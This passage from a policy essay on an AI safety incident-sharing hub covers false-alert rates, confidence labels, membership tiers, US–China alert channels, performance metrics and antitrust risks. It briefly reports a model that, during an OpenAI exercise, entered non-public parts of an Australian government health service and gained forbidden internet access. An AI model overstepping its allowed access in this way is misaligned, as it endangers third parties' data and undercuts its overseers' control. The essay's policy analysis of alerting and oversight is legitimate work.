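About 84 percent of the alerts are therefore false. If the tests caught every real danger, the chance that an alert was real would rise only to 17 percent. Cutting mistaken flags from 10 percent to 1 percent would instead raise it to 65 percent, so teams that want recipients to keep taking alerts seriously should work on mistaken flags first.

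A second check helps almost as much. Suppose another team, with the same error rates, tries to reproduce each of the 116 alerts:

| Confidence label | Alerts | Real dangers (on average) | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 116 | 18 | 16% |
| Reproduced | 26 | 16.2 | 62% |
| Not reproduced | 90 | 1.8 | 2% |

With labels like these, the sender can send the alert immediately as "unchecked" and change the label when the second team reports.

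Recipients can then base their response on how likely the danger is to be real. Suppose acting on a real danger saves a company $10 million. A test that costs $50,000 is worth running if the chance of danger is above 0.5 percent, so the company should run it even for an alert that the second team failed to reproduce. Delaying a release at a cost of $5 million makes sense only above 50 percent, so the company should do that only once the alert is labeled "reproduced".

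These figures are invented, and they depend heavily on the two teams making mistakes independently. If half of the false alerts came from a faulty grading program that both teams used, the second team would wrongly confirm all of them, and only 23 percent of the "reproduced" alerts would be real. The second team should therefore use different prompts and a different grader.

The hub can check the labels against what happened later. About six in ten of the alerts that a member labels 60 percent likely should turn out to be real. This is fairer than counting false alarms, which would discourage members from reporting anything uncertain.

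### Who should belong?

*AI Integrity* proposes a centre with five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and four US security bodies, including the FBI. Including cloud providers is sensible because they may be able to stop a thief from copying model weights. Including the FBI is harder to justify, because a company's lawyers might treat every near miss as possible evidence if investigators were present.

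The proposed centre would leave out smaller developers, independent researchers and foreign institutes. Some smaller developers are interested. Mistral and Cohere, both outside the Frontier Model Forum, signed the Paris Call (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

But each new member is another possible leak. If every member has a 2 percent chance of leaking a dangerous detail in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 18 percent with 10 members and 55 percent with 40. Gekker and colleagues suggest that networks explore tiered access, which would let a network grow without showing everything to everyone:

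- Frontier developers and government testing institutes get full technical details if they can protect them.
- Smaller developers get a description and a way to test their models, and the full details if a model fails.
- Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, get their checks before release, because they can't repair the copies afterwards. The hub could run known jailbreaks on the model itself and hand over only the results.
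- Cloud providers get warnings about theft and hostile accounts.
- Independent researchers can submit findings and follow what happens to them, but don't see other people's jailbreaks.

Developers of open-weight models have more use for an early warning that models of a certain size have begun to show a dangerous ability than for reports of jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are not the main worry for these models, since a user can often remove the safeguards by training the model further.

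### Links across borders

The international network of government AI institutes covers Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, but not China. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and have completed their first guide to good practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Common methods make it easier for one institute to interpret another's warning, but the network's published work covers how to test models, not how to send alerts.

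Pairs of institutes go further. In October the UK and Canada renewed a partnership that emphasises sharing information on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, and they are exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects institutes to exchange collections of dangerous model answers and even the dates on which companies plan to start training, which would require secure systems. Companies would also benefit because they would not have to give the same information to each government separately, though few would want their training dates shared widely.

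These links are limited by each institute's access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. If a company fell out with one institute, several countries could end up less informed.

The US and China have agreed on their own channel for AI incidents, which the White House announced on 25 September 2026 and China confirmed the next day (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

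By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Such a mistake could easily happen. In June, during an internal OpenAI exercise, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials there would need to hear within hours that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

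The US and Chinese presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI at their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Neither point settles how an alert would work. The US had tightened its limits on AI chip exports just before the meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect such curbs to test the relationship. Duty officers on each side, a common form and a monthly test message would be modest next steps that require little trust between the two governments.

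Chinese developers are unlikely to join an American industry hub soon. Anthropic has accused three of them of copying its models, and export controls limit what a US company may send. Still, staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax were among the contributors to a November report in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) that calls for coordinated incident reporting across borders. The report does not bind any of those companies. It assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

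A hub could begin with warnings that help everyone and reveal almost nothing, such as advice to check whether a hacking test has open internet access. Kyle Chan of Brookings likewise suggests that US-Chinese cooperation might start with limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details. These exchanges should exclude working jailbreaks and news of unreleased models' abilities.

### Measuring whether it works

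| Measure | What it reveals | How a member could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to receipt | Speed | Recording a late date for detection |
| Share of alerts checked on time | Readiness of recipients | Running a token check |
| Share of alerts acted on | Usefulness | Counting trivial changes |
| Share of drills answered on time | Whether contacts still work | Adding staff when a drill seems likely |
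| Share of relevant incidents that members sent | Silence | Leaving incidents out of the log |

The measured time a warning takes can vary greatly depending on what counts as detection. OpenAI's warning to Hugging Face took 55 days counted from the first sign of forbidden internet access, but about one day counted from the alert that led OpenAI to the break-in. A hub should record both dates, since delays in investigation and delays in legal review need different remedies. Because one very late warning can matter more than many quick ones, it should also publish the slowest tenth of cases along with the median.

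A high share of alerts acted on isn't always a good sign, because members that act on nearly every alert may be receiving only the obvious cases. A member that checks an alert and rightly dismisses it has also done its job.

Members' failures to share incidents are the hardest thing to measure. An outside auditor could draw 50 incidents at random from a member's internal log and count how many met the network's criteria for sharing. If 20 did and the member had shared 12 of them, its sharing rate was 60 percent. Without such audits, a network could have excellent performance figures even if its members hid their worst problems.

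### Could the leaders use it to shut others out?

A small club of leading companies could use its warnings as a competitive advantage. Members would fix flaws that newcomers didn't know they had, and could then tell customers that outsiders were unsafe. They could also set entry requirements that only rich companies could meet. Critics such as Hanley and Rao already distrust the leading companies' reasons for wanting an antitrust exemption.

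Several rules would make this harder. The hub could publish its entry criteria and base them on whether an applicant can protect information, regardless of its size or views on regulation. It could set fees according to revenue, give smaller developers and independent researchers seats on the board, and let an outside panel hear appeals from rejected applicants. Urgent warnings should reach every developer likely to be affected, including those that would never qualify for membership.

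The hub should also only share information. Gekker and colleagues want to keep it separate from product and commercial coordination and to guard against mission creep. If the hub also certified models or advised on release dates, its members would have a reason to keep rivals out. It would be tempting to add such functions by merging the hub with the planned standards body.

Even with these rules, members will not be equal. The companies with the most capable models will usually meet new dangers first, and their staff will understand a warning sooner than a team of ten at a start-up. The hub could narrow that gap by using the largest members' fees to employ a few engineers who help small developers test and repair their models.
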